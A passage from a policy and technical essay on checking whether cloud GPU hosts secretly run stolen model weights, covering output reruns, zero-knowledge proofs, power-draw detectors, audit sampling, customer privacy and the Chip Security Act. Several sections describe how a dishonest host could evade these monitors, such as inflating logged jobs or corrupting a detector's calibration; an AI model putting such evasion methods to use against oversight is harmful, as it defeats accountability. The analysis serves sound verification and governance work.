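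*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check outputs despite this noise. The host and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. The auditor goes through the host's answer token by token, rather than generating a new one, and checks how far each choice was from the one the reference model would have made. An honest host's choices should differ from the reference model's only occasionally, when two tokens were almost tied.

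The researchers tested the method by trying to detect a model whose weights had been reduced to four bits each. This is difficult because the altered model gives nearly the same answers as the original. After 300 tokens of output, the method scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. A second version, which also compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens to reach the same score. Both versions should therefore detect a completely different model easily.

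The check would catch the host if the host logged Harbour's answers as the work of an open model, but it has no reason to log them at all. A careful host would log only genuine jobs for honest customers and exaggerate each one slightly. It could hide 1% of the GPUs by spreading 9,900 GPUs' worth of work over 10,000, so that every job appeared to take about 1% longer than it did. Ordinary variation in running time could easily be larger than that, so reruns are poor at exposing many small exaggerations, though they are good at exposing a few large ones. Baker and colleagues list predicting how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster as an open research problem.

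### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the rerun. It is a short piece of data that lets the verifier check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the secret numbers in it. A host could prove that an answer came from a model with a registered commitment, which works much like a hash, without revealing the weights. The verifier would not have to trust Nvidia's keys or the host's hardware, because the proof would be just as reliable if someone had opened the chip.

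Proving an inference takes far longer than running the model. In tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the zkLLM system needed 388 seconds to prove a single inference by Llama 2 7B. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and tokens.

| System | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hardware | Zero-knowledge |
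|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | Nvidia A100 | Yes |
| FlashProve | 0.56, counting only the parameters each token uses | Nvidia H100 and 24 processor cores | Yes |
| Sable, on a 32-billion-parameter model | 0.48 to 0.75 | A GPU with 3.5 times as many cores as an A100 | No |

A picosecond is a trillionth of a second, so if Harbour's model used all of its trillion parameters for every token, FlashProve's rate would come to 0.56 seconds per token on one H100. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter and token. At 10^15 operations a second, the ordinary calculation takes 0.002 seconds:

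0.56 ÷ 0.002 = 280

Real GPUs run well below their top speed, so the true ratio may be closer to 100. A host that proved every answer would still need roughly a hundred GPUs generating proofs for each GPU serving customers. Proving one answer in 10,000 would add only 1% to 3% to the work, which seems practical. *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves each layer separately, with proofs of only a few kilobytes, but its measurements cover only models up to 768 numbers wide, while Llama 2 7B is 4,096 wide.

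Proofs can take less computation if the verifier accepts weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a protocol in which the machine hashes all the intermediate values of a calculation into a Merkle tree, then reveals only the values along one path through the network. Hashing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12. But the proof includes the weights along that path, so the verifier sees a small part of the model.

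Even a perfect proof with no computing overhead would cover only the answers that the host chose to prove. A host can prove that a GPU ran an open model at noon, but not that it did nothing else that day.

### Counting operations and watching cables

The verifier could instead count how much work each GPU did and compare the count with the log. A model with 70 billion parameters that processes a million tokens needs about:

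2 × 70 billion × 1 million = 1.4 × 10^17 operations

If the GPU's counter shows 7 × 10^17 operations over the same period, the log accounts for only a fifth of them. Ansari reports that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic to other chips and power. However, engineers built them for debugging, and Monfared and colleagues point out that a host with full control of the server can reset them or forge their readings. O'Gara and colleagues propose meters in a protected part of the chip, which would sign the readings. Even then, the log would only approximately match the count, because legitimate programs repeat and waste some calculations.

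A signed hourly total would presumably reveal much less about customers' work than the detailed counters that Nvidia turns off in full confidential mode.

Network metering measures traffic on the cables instead of activity on the chips. Gloria Z describes a gateway that all of a data center's encrypted traffic must pass through. The auditor picks packets at random, and the host has to show that each one belongs to a job it had already logged. Harbour's questions and answers would have to leave the building, so in principle some of their packets would have no matching log entry.

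In practice there would be few such packets to find. A thousand tokens is a few kilobytes of text, so even a busy hidden model would produce less traffic than a single video stream. Uploading the weights would be much easier to notice, since two terabytes take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. But the film studio sends files of that size too, and a host helping Harbour could carry the weights in on a drive.

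Baker and colleagues also consider taps on the cables between accelerators. Harbour's two servers exchange data for every token, so a tap could reveal that they were running one large model together. But if Harbour shrank the model to 500 gigabytes, it would fit on one eight-GPU server and nothing would cross the cable between servers. A tap would then have to be inside the server, and Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. They expect that people will be able to circumvent most technical monitoring until much more research is done.

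### What power draw reveals

A GPU's power use changes with its workload, and a sensor on the supply cable can measure it without the host's help. Most research in this area tries to detect hidden training. Ansari cites an older result in which classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. They used records from MIT's Supercloud cluster, including power draw, network traffic and how busy the chips were, but nobody had tried to disguise the jobs.

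In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine kinds of Nvidia GPU and recorded nine basic readings once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. On the hardest unfamiliar disguises, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The method also depends on the host being unable to fake the readings, which come from the GPU's own software.

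An external sensor avoids that assumption. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It recognised training mainly by its weight updates. When they disguised training as inference in four ways, an improved detector caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four.

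Harbour never updates the weights, so a detector that looks for weight updates would correctly classify its stolen model as inference, along with most of the other models in the building. But the same detectors could be useful on the machines that a host leaves unrestricted for training. A sensor there could check that customers really did train models, and raise an alarm if a machine only ran inference for weeks. Harbour could mix in some real training as cover, but that would use up some of its GPU time. None of these researchers tested whether inference could be disguised as training.

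For machines that are supposed to run inference, the verifier would need to recognise the declared job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested something close to this. Its detector was trained only on permitted work on one H200, which was either idle or running a small language model that was reading prompts or writing answers. The detector raised an alarm at anything different. On the test day, it caught all 188 usable episodes of training hidden among the inference, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

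The weak point was the recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could later fail to flag it. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level hid the hardest case completely. The detector then raised no alarms on honest work, so nobody would have noticed the problem. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must supervise the recording and later test the detector with jobs they know are forbidden.

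This would be much harder in a commercial cloud. When the recording left out prompt-reading, the detector flagged all prompt-reading, even though the same model was doing it. When the recording came from a single session, the detector also flagged 29% of honest answer-writing on other days. With customers like the film studio, an inspector would either have to make new recordings constantly or get used to ignoring alarms.

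Kimpson also did not test undeclared inference with a different model, which is what Harbour would be doing. Some evidence suggests a monitor could recognise it. Rahman and Tajdari describe an earlier system, WAVE, that distinguished families of models during inference with 87% to 93% accuracy. But WAVE relied on detailed performance counters, and reading them made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. Two models with similar designs might also look alike on a power trace, and a thief could choose which open model to imitate.

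A single meter for the whole building would be cheaper than 10,000 probes. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that such a meter could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, because all the GPUs in a training run speed up and slow down together. Harbour's 16 GPUs would account for about 0.16% of the power and would not show this pattern, so a building's meter would almost certainly miss them. A meter on each server could at least expose the crudest false report, in which the host lists a GPU as idle while it draws hundreds of watts.

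### How many checks an audit needs

The most promising approach is to combine these methods, so that a host has to make any false record consistent with all the others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that nobody could verify agreements between states about computation in data centers today, but that this should be possible after five years of serious effort. An audit of ordinary commercial hosts might take less effort, and its basic arithmetic is simple.

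Suppose a fraction f of the jobs in the log are illicit and the auditor checks n of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest job. The chance that all n do so is (1 − f)^n, which leaves:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For f = 1% and n = 300, this gives:

1 − 0.99^300 = 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the percentage of jobs that are illicit, but hardly at all on the size of the log. If 1% of jobs are illicit, three hundred checks work about as well for ten million jobs as for a hundred thousand.

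| Illicit share of the log | 100 checks | 300 checks | 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.16% (16 GPUs in 10,000) | 15% | 38% | 96% |

At 100 checks a day, an auditor would have a 95% chance of finding Harbour's share within 19 days. Daily checks are much better than a single inspection because Harbour wants to run the model for months, and each further day adds to its risk of being caught. The checks also have to be accurate. If they identified only half of the illicit jobs they landed on, the chance of detection for f = 1% and n = 300 would fall from 95% to 78%. If one legitimate job in a hundred looked suspicious, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms to investigate.

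The formula also assumes that the illicit jobs appear in the log. If the host leaves out Harbour's jobs, f is zero, and the auditor will find nothing however many checks it makes. So the auditor should instead choose a GPU from the register and an hour at random, and ask the host what that GPU was doing. If the log has no entry for that GPU and hour, the check fails. To stop the host from inventing an answer afterwards, the auditor would require it to send a hash of the complete log every hour, before the host knew which GPUs would be checked.

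The host could still claim that Harbour's GPUs had been helping with the hospital's work, by exaggerating that work slightly, which a rerun would miss. Attestation makes this harder because the report from the hospital's virtual machine identifies the GPUs attached to it. If every log entry had to include that report, the host could not add 16 more GPUs to the hospital's job without forging signatures, which would probably require a physical attack on a server. The host could lend Harbour a GPU between customers, but it would have to report those hours as idle, and the server's power meter would show that the GPU was in use.

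## Protecting the privacy of cloud customers

The logs, hourly reports and power readings that would expose a dishonest host also contain information about honest customers' work. Suppose a bank rents accelerators from the same host as Harbour and uses an unmodified open model to detect fraudulent payments. The bank pays for confidential computing so that the host cannot read the transactions of the bank's customers. The proposed reports would not contain those transactions, but a hash, a time and a count of operations can still reveal which model the bank uses, when it uses it and how much.

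### What the reports give away

Anyone who sees the hash of the bank's model can identify it by hashing public models until one matches. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second could hash 1,000 models of 140 gigabytes each in about 39 hours, and could then look up any customer's hash instantly. A fraudster who identified the bank's model this way could download the same model and study what it misses.

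The hash of a private model matches no public model, but it still reveals information about the customer. If two hospitals report the same unknown hash, they probably share a supplier or are working together. A change in the hash shows when a hospital updated its model. If a university group later publishes its model, anyone who kept the old reports can match the hash and see how long the group had been running the model and on how many accelerators.

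A Merkle proof also reveals roughly how large the model is, because a model with more pieces needs more hashes in each proof. If each piece is one gigabyte, a proof with 11 hashes means the model is between one and two terabytes. Designers could prevent this by padding every tree to the same depth.

Operation counts show how heavily a customer uses its model. At two operations per parameter and token, a day's count of 1.4 × 10^19 operations on a 70-billion-parameter model gives:

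1.4 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 70 billion) = 100 million tokens

If the customer is a start-up that charges by the token, a competitor could use this to estimate its sales. Gloria Z warns that even the timing and volume of traffic can identify individual users if an observer can match these patterns with known requests.

Nvidia already offers a service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that collects usage figures. It was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025. The operator of a data center installs a program that sends readings such as power use, memory bandwidth and how busy each GPU is to a portal that Nvidia hosts. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI) outside the US to use the service.

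Nvidia's requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is meant to verify which chips they have and where the chips are. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date and few details of the location checks. The published descriptions don't suggest that the tool identifies model weights. But a bank that rents chips from a neocloud is not Nvidia's direct customer, so it may have no say in which readings leave the data center.

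### Hiding the bank's choice of model

The bank can hide its model's hash by mixing it with a secret random number, called a salt. The TEE generates a new salt for each report and computes:

commitment = hash(salt + model hash)

Here are two days of reports, with made-up values shortened to four characters:

| Day | Model hash | Salt | Value in a plain report | Value in a salted report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
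| Monday | 7c4f | e91a | 7c4f | 03bd |
| Tuesday | 7c4f | 52d8 | 7c4f | b6f0 |

An outsider who has hashed the public models will recognise 7c4f. The salted values match none of the outsider's hashes, and the outsider cannot tell from them that the bank ran the same model on both days. To test a guess, the outsider would need the salt, and a 256-bit salt has too many possible values to try. A four-digit salt would not protect the bank, because 10,000 salts and 1,000 models make only 10 million combinations, which a laptop could try in seconds.

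The commitment also prevents the bank from later naming a different model, because it would have to find another salt and hash that produce the same commitment. If an auditor has a good reason to ask, the bank reveals the salt and the model hash, and the auditor recomputes the commitment. Harbour would claim to have lost its salts, so the scheme would have to treat a lost salt as a violation or have the TEE send an encrypted copy to a third party.

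A commitment alone does not show that the model is allowed. Harbour's commitments would look as random as the bank's, so someone or something still has to compare the hidden hash with a list.

### Reports that reveal less

| Design | What the authorities would not learn | Abuse it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the TEE answers yes or no | Which model the customer runs | A disguised copy that passes, with no record to re-examine later |
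| Proof that the model is on an approved list | Which entry on the list it is | A licence that Harbour got by fraud |
| Totals for the whole site | Anything about a single customer | A few accelerators among thousands |
| Verifier run by the customer's own government | Details, if the authorities are foreign | A theft that the local government prefers to ignore |
| Several verifiers who must act together | Details, unless enough of them agree to look | A theft that they are too slow or divided to investigate |

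The yes-or-no design is the simplest. A small program in the bank's confidential virtual machine hashes the weights and compares the hash with the list. It then signs the answer together with the verifier's nonce, the chip's identity and the version of the list. IFP proposes the same principle for safety tests, where hardware would confirm that a model had passed without revealing anything else about it.

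Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal which model the bank is running if the authorities choose the list. If the list contains only one model, a "yes" identifies it. With longer lists, each answer can rule out half the remaining possibilities, so 21 questions are enough to single out one of two million models (2^21 is about 2.1 million). Every customer should therefore be checked against the same published list, and the authorities should not be able to ask extra questions.

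Gloria Z describes a related attack on private AI services, in which the attacker gives one user a secretly altered version of the software. She proposes a public log of every release, and the list could go in the same log. The TEE could also sign a salted commitment along with each answer, so an auditor could still investigate a theft that a developer discovered months later.

The bank could instead prove that its model is on an approved list without revealing which entry. The TEE signs a salted commitment to the model's hash, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that this hash is in the list's Merkle tree. For a list of two million models, the proof covers only about 21 hashes in the tree plus the commitment, so it takes far less computation than proving a whole inference. The cryptocurrency Zcash already uses such proofs to let a payer show that a coin is in a tree with room for about four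 billion entries without revealing which coin.

The proof hides very little if the list of licences is short. A weight licence also has to name the hardware, so if only one licence names the bank's accelerators, anyone who can read the list will know which model the bank runs. To prevent this, the issuer would have to publish cryptographic commitments to the licences instead of the licences themselves.

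With site totals, the host would report only that all 10,000 accelerators had passed, or how many had failed. But changes in the totals can reveal a customer's usage. If 9,000 accelerators were in use one week and 9,016 the next, and the bank was the only new customer, the additional 16 are the bank's. Adding or subtracting a random number up to 20 would hide the bank's usage, but it would also hide Harbour's 16 accelerators.

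A verifier in the customer's own country could read the details and send the US government only a verdict. That would suit a bank that worries about foreign intelligence agencies, but a newspaper that investigates its own government might trust a domestic verifier least. Gloria Z points out that the verifier need not be a government at all. Three organisations in different countries could each hold part of the key that opens the commitments, with any two parts needed to use it. No single organisation could then spy on a customer, or block an investigation by withholding its part.

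### Customers who bought privacy

Customers object that they rent confidential computing so that nobody inspects their work, and a compulsory check runs someone else's program inside their protected environment. The program has to read the model weights, which may be a company's most valuable secret. A bug or a deliberate change in the program could send the weights to the people the company wanted to hide them from.

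The same TEE can limit what the checking program sends out. Customers could read the program's source code, use a reproducible build to confirm that the same program is running on their machine, and require a report format that leaves no room for hidden data. In the private AI services that Gloria Z examined, users already check attestations to confirm that the company cannot see their messages. A third party can check the same attestations without seeing the messages. She suggests that this could also show that a government was not using an AI system for surveillance.

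This works well for a customer who runs a standard program with private weights, but less well for a developer whose program is also secret. The verifier has to know that the program cannot load unlicensed weights, and an auditor who reads the code to check this may learn how the model works. Gloria Z does not settle whether developers can keep such designs private without making the audit unreliable.

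### The chip industry and the Clipper chip

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in its March 2026 *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*. It warned that complex and unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips.

The bill mainly concerns the location of chips, and the industry's case on location looks weaker than it did. The news site Infobae reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Some companies, including GeoComply, which works on location checks, have also signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location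 tracking gains industry support*, a press report from June 2026. But none of this shows that chips can recognise stolen weights, and nobody has built a check that does so, so "untested" is a fair description.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compares the bill's requirements with the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Clipper encrypted phone calls and other data but let the government decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The Center fears that attackers could exploit a mandatory mechanism in AI chips to locate or disable sensitive machines. If a hospital's systems had no backup, patients could die in a shutdown. Old chips would also keep their weaknesses long after the rules changed.

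The comparison is only partly apt. Clipper existed to let officials read private conversations, whereas a yes-or-no weight check would give them no key to the bank's data. The Center describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access, but the researcher, Matt Blaze, had shown that users could evade the government's access. Clipper protected the data field that officials needed with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could keep trying false fields until the chip accepted one. For a weight check, this flaw is more relevant to the risk of Harbour cheating than to the risk of officials eavesdropping.

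If chips can refuse weights, a faulty list or a stolen signing key could stop thousands of honest customers at once. Designers could let accelerators keep running for a week after the licensing service fails, which would give the hospital time to react. But Harbour would get the same week, and an attacker who could make the service fail repeatedly would get longer. A chip that only reports hashes avoids this danger because it cannot stop a job.

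### Nvidia, Beijing and the fear of a kill switch

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected any such control in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He called a hardware kill switch a gift to hackers and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. A phone owner can choose to turn on remote wiping, he argued, but a control built into the hardware would be a flaw the user could never remove.

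The post came after China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* recounts. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed ways to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely, which Nvidia denied.

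An open design would address the suspicion of a secret back door, since outsiders could examine the part that checks the weights. IFP recommends developing such hardware publicly for this reason. But openness would not reassure a Chinese customer who objects to American control. If the US government openly required chips that block unlicensed weights, it would confirm part of what the Chinese government had alleged.

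Nvidia's own conduct weakens its objection to all built-in limits. In 2021 it sold cards that slowed cryptocurrency mining, a legal use that many buyers wanted. Its new requirement for neoclouds also goes beyond the voluntary software that Reber defended. A reporting rule might therefore be compatible with the company's current position, but a chip that blocks a model from running would not be, because Nvidia still maintained in a statement quoted by the hardware news site Wccftech that neither it nor a remote actor could disable its GPUs.

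Foster wants chips to stop booting if they lack a proper export licence (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, 2025). According to Infobae, he plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before going online. Foreign governments have reason to worry, because a country that relied on such chips for its hospitals and banks would also rely on the United States to keep renewing the licences.

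Southeast Asian governments have so far been more diplomatic than Beijing. After the US tightened its chip rules for the region in November 2026, Singapore said that it did not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with Washington (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Okun and Viterale write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that the region's governments have long asked the US and China not to make them choose sides. Companies could face conflicting demands from the two countries. In May 2025 China warned that firms that carried out US restrictions on Huawei's chips might be breaking Chinese law, and it could say the same about a check on model weights.

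The US government can already refuse to sell a country more chips, but expiring licences would also let it stop the chips that country already has from running. One remedy is to accept a licence signed by any two of three parties, including the government of the host country. Another is to let licences for existing models last indefinitely, so that the US government could refuse new models without stopping old ones. However, a permanent licence would greatly help Harbour if it ever obtained one by fraud.

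Shared control of the licences would also achieve little if Nvidia alone could replace the firmware that checks them, because US law could compel the company to do so. Firmware updates would therefore need the same shared signatures. This would reassure the host's government but also let it delay a security fix.

### The owner's right to override

Programmers had a similar argument in the early 2000s, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM and other companies promoted "trusted computing", which put an attestation chip in ordinary PCs. Critics such as Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that companies would use the chip to control what people did with their own computers. A website might, for instance, require attestation and turn away anyone using a competitor's browser.

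In 2003 Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed a remedy called owner override. An owner sitting at her PC could make its chip sign a report describing software of her choice instead of the software the PC was running. She could still use accurate reports to detect a hacker's changes, but a website could no longer use attestation to dictate which browser she used. The industry did not adopt the idea, which would have made the reports useless to anyone who needed proof that the owner could not fake.

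An override would defeat the weight check. The host owns the accelerators, so a host that was helping Harbour could produce false reports without opening a server. The override would also harm the bank, which uses attestation to protect itself from the host. Schoen's argument is therefore much weaker in a rented data center than on a home computer, where the owner and the user are usually the same person.

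It still applies to a university or company that buys accelerators for its own use. The scheme could exempt such owners, but Harbour's owners might then buy 16 accelerators and claim the exemption. Without an exemption, attestation could spread to machines that nobody rents out. In a short newsletter, *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever*, Patel fears that a few chip makers would become permanent gatekeepers if regulators or large companies demanded attestation everywhere.

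### The power to refuse a model

A private report keeps the bank's choice of model secret, but it does not guarantee that the bank may run that model. Under an allowlist, the authority that signs the licences decides which models customers can run. It could block a model for every customer without ever learning who uses it.

An American licensing authority would probably come under pressure to refuse the open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other Chinese firms that US agencies accuse of distillation. The weights of these models are not copies of a stolen file, so blocking them would not help prevent weight theft. Customers in many countries use these models and would lose them on every accelerator in the scheme if the authority refused them.

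The law could let the authority refuse a licence only for a confirmed match with a closed model that a developer had registered. It could require written reasons for any refusal and allow appeals to a body outside the authority's own government. It could also grant a licence automatically if the authority had not replied within, say, five days, although this would help Harbour whenever the office was overloaded. These rules would make abuse harder and more visible, but a later government could still use the same chips to enforce a different list.

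A blocklist gives the authorities less power, and if it is public, every developer can check whether its own models are on it. The authorities could also promise never to list a model that its maker has published. Leaked models, such as Mistral's Miqu-70B, would still be awkward to handle. Many people may download such a model without knowing where it came from, and the authorities would have to decide whether to block them all.

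### Open-weight developers, researchers and small firms

An attestation report that names an open model would do its developers little harm, since the model is already public. Their users may mind much more, and salted commitments would protect them. A blocklist would hardly affect the developers, but an allowlist would hurt them because the appeal of an open model is that anyone can download it, adapt it and run it anywhere. The developers would need an approver's permission for the original model and, unless adapted copies were approved automatically, for every version their users made.

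Researchers often have more to keep private than other customers and are less able to wait for approval. A competing laboratory could infer that a group was close to a result from how often its hash changed and how many accelerators it was using. Sealed commitments would prevent this, but they would not help a researcher who needs permission for a program that she plans to run once. Some researchers already face other delays. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies says that research institutes that want to own chips are among those in Southeast Asia most affected by the new US rules. He expects companies that rent from a US cloud provider to be less affected.

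The main burden on small firms is likely to be paperwork. If each licence application took two days, a start-up that adapted its model every week would spend two-fifths of one employee's time on applications. A large company could give the job to a compliance department. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried about vilifying a whole region, but he was willing to accept more checks if they helped his customers get chips.

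Site totals also hide a customer's activity less well at small hosts. A start-up renting eight accelerators barely affects the total at a site with 10,000, but it accounts for a fifth of the activity at a local host with 40. If small hosts also had to pay for seals and inspections that large cloud companies could avoid, their prices would rise. The start-up might then move to a large American cloud for both privacy and price, adding to the dependence that many of these governments want to avoid.

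## Getting the requirement into overseas data centers

Harbour would avoid any host that checked its customers' weights, so the check would help only if most hosts had to install it. Few hosts would volunteer, because the check costs money and some honest customers dislike it. The US government has no direct authority over a data center in Southeast Asia, but it controls exports of the American-designed accelerators it uses. Companies that do business with the host also have some influence, and the host's own government has the most.

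| Lever | Who has to comply | Which accelerators it reaches | What the government or company can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on an export licence | The exporter, and usually the host | New shipments that need a licence | Fine the company and refuse further licences |
| Duty on the chip maker | Nvidia and other chip designers | New accelerators sent abroad | Fine the chip maker |
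| Contract with the host | The host | Any that the contract names, including old ones | Stop supplying or renting from the host |
| The host country's own law | Every host in the country | All of them, including Chinese models | Fine the host or close it |

### Four levers

Some shipments of advanced accelerators need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can attach conditions to a licence, for example on who may use the chips and for what. It could add a condition that the host run a weight check and report the results. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the civil penalty for a violation can reach twice the value of the transaction. For 10,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each, that comes to:

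2 × 10,000 × $30,000 = $600 million

No host would risk that much for the rent on Harbour's 16 accelerators if it expected to be caught. But if the host is in a country that can receive accelerators without a licence, BIS has no licence to attach the condition to.

Placing the duty on chip designers avoids this gap. Every new accelerator would leave the factory with the check installed, wherever it was going, and the government would deal with a handful of designers instead of hundreds of hosts. However, a host can still turn the check off unless the chip cannot run without it, and someone would then have to notice the missing reports.

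Requiring the check by contract is quicker than passing a new law. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a host that doesn't run the check. A developer that rents 50,000 accelerators from a host could insist that the host also run it for other customers. The weakness is that a company has to enforce the contract against its own customers.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, illustrates the problem. On December 3, 2026, senators questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the company's sales to Megaspeed and the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. Patience, a technology commentator who watched the hearing, writes that Huang repeatedly could not recall when he learned that Megaspeed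 was on Nvidia's own no-sell list. Whatever investigators conclude about Megaspeed, Nvidia would face the same conflict if Harbour's host were a large customer.

The host country's own law would have the widest reach. It could cover second-hand and Chinese accelerators, which American rules on new exports mostly don't cover, and it could give inspectors the right to enter data centers. Malaysia took a step in this direction in July 2025, when it began requiring permits to export or re-ship high-performance American AI chips. But those permits only control where the chips go, and a government that wants to attract data centers has little reason of its own to protect an American developer's weights. It would probably expect something in return, such as easier access to chips.

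### When a report fails

BIS would be the obvious body to check compliance with an American requirement, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. If each accelerator reported hourly, a hundred sites with 10,000 accelerators each would send 24 million reports a day. Software could read them, but if one in 100,000 failed because of a crash or a network fault, someone would still have to explain 240 failures a day.

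The chip maker or a private auditor would therefore probably deal with routine failures and pass only unexplained ones to BIS. Either might be tempted to overlook a problem, since the chip maker sells to the host and the host might pay the auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing the auditors itself and rechecking a sample of the cases they close.

The response should depend on what went wrong. A single missing report calls for a restart and another try. If the same 16 accelerators keep missing reports, an inspector should visit. If a report matches a registered stolen model, the host should suspend the machine without warning the customer, because Harbour could delete the file within seconds.

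BIS could punish a host that refused to do this by putting it on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American goods and technology. That would ruin a host that needs new Nvidia chips every year. The same penalty would have little effect on Harbour's owners, who could register another company and start again with another host.

### The Chip Security Act

The closest Congress has come to imposing a duty on chip makers is the *Chip Security Act*, a bill against chip smuggling. The original Senate version (Cotton, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require advanced chips to have location verification before export. Commerce would also have had to finish a study of further mechanisms, including "workload verification methods", within a year of enactment. If it judged any of them appropriate, it would have had to require them within two years.

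The bill did not define "workload verification," which could have covered anything from distinguishing training from inference to reporting a hash of the weights. The term still offered a clear way to bring a weight check into American law. An industry group attacked the phrase in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up revision from July 2025, appears to delete the phrase. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a clean House draft from that August, omits it. So does Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which offered the bill as an addition to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

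| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, August 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the first mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline for requiring it | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Workload verification on the list to study | Yes | No | No |
| Ways to alter illicitly acquired chips on the list | Yes | No | No |
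| Further mechanisms that Commerce favours | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Clause on kill switches | None | Yes | Yes |

Under the June 2026 text, exported chips would need a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". Commerce could accept on-site audits, a location check over the network or some other method that gives it enough confidence. It could also accept periodic "attestations" from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. These would be statements by the company, without signatures from the chips.

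Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits only have to be "periodic". Hosts who can predict an inspection can move the evidence out beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise and read the March 2026 version, but the June text uses the same word. The objection would be just as serious for a weight check, since Harbour can remove a file much faster than a smuggler can a rack of servers.

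The June text doesn't ban workload monitoring. The closest clause is a rule of interpretation, under which nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The rule would probably cover a chip that refused unlicensed weights, but probably not one that only reported a hash.

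The rule also limits only what this section directs Commerce to do. Another clause preserves the department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could probably still make a weight check a condition of an export licence. The June wording is weaker than "explicitly forbidding backdoors", which is how the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the text.

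Commerce could also try to revive workload verification through its later studies of improvements. The list of methods to examine still ends with any other method for "the prevention of unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. But the purposes of those studies have narrowed. The 2025 versions allowed mechanisms that served any national security or foreign policy objective, while the June text concentrates on compliance with export law, American technological leadership and smuggling, which Harbour's host has not done.

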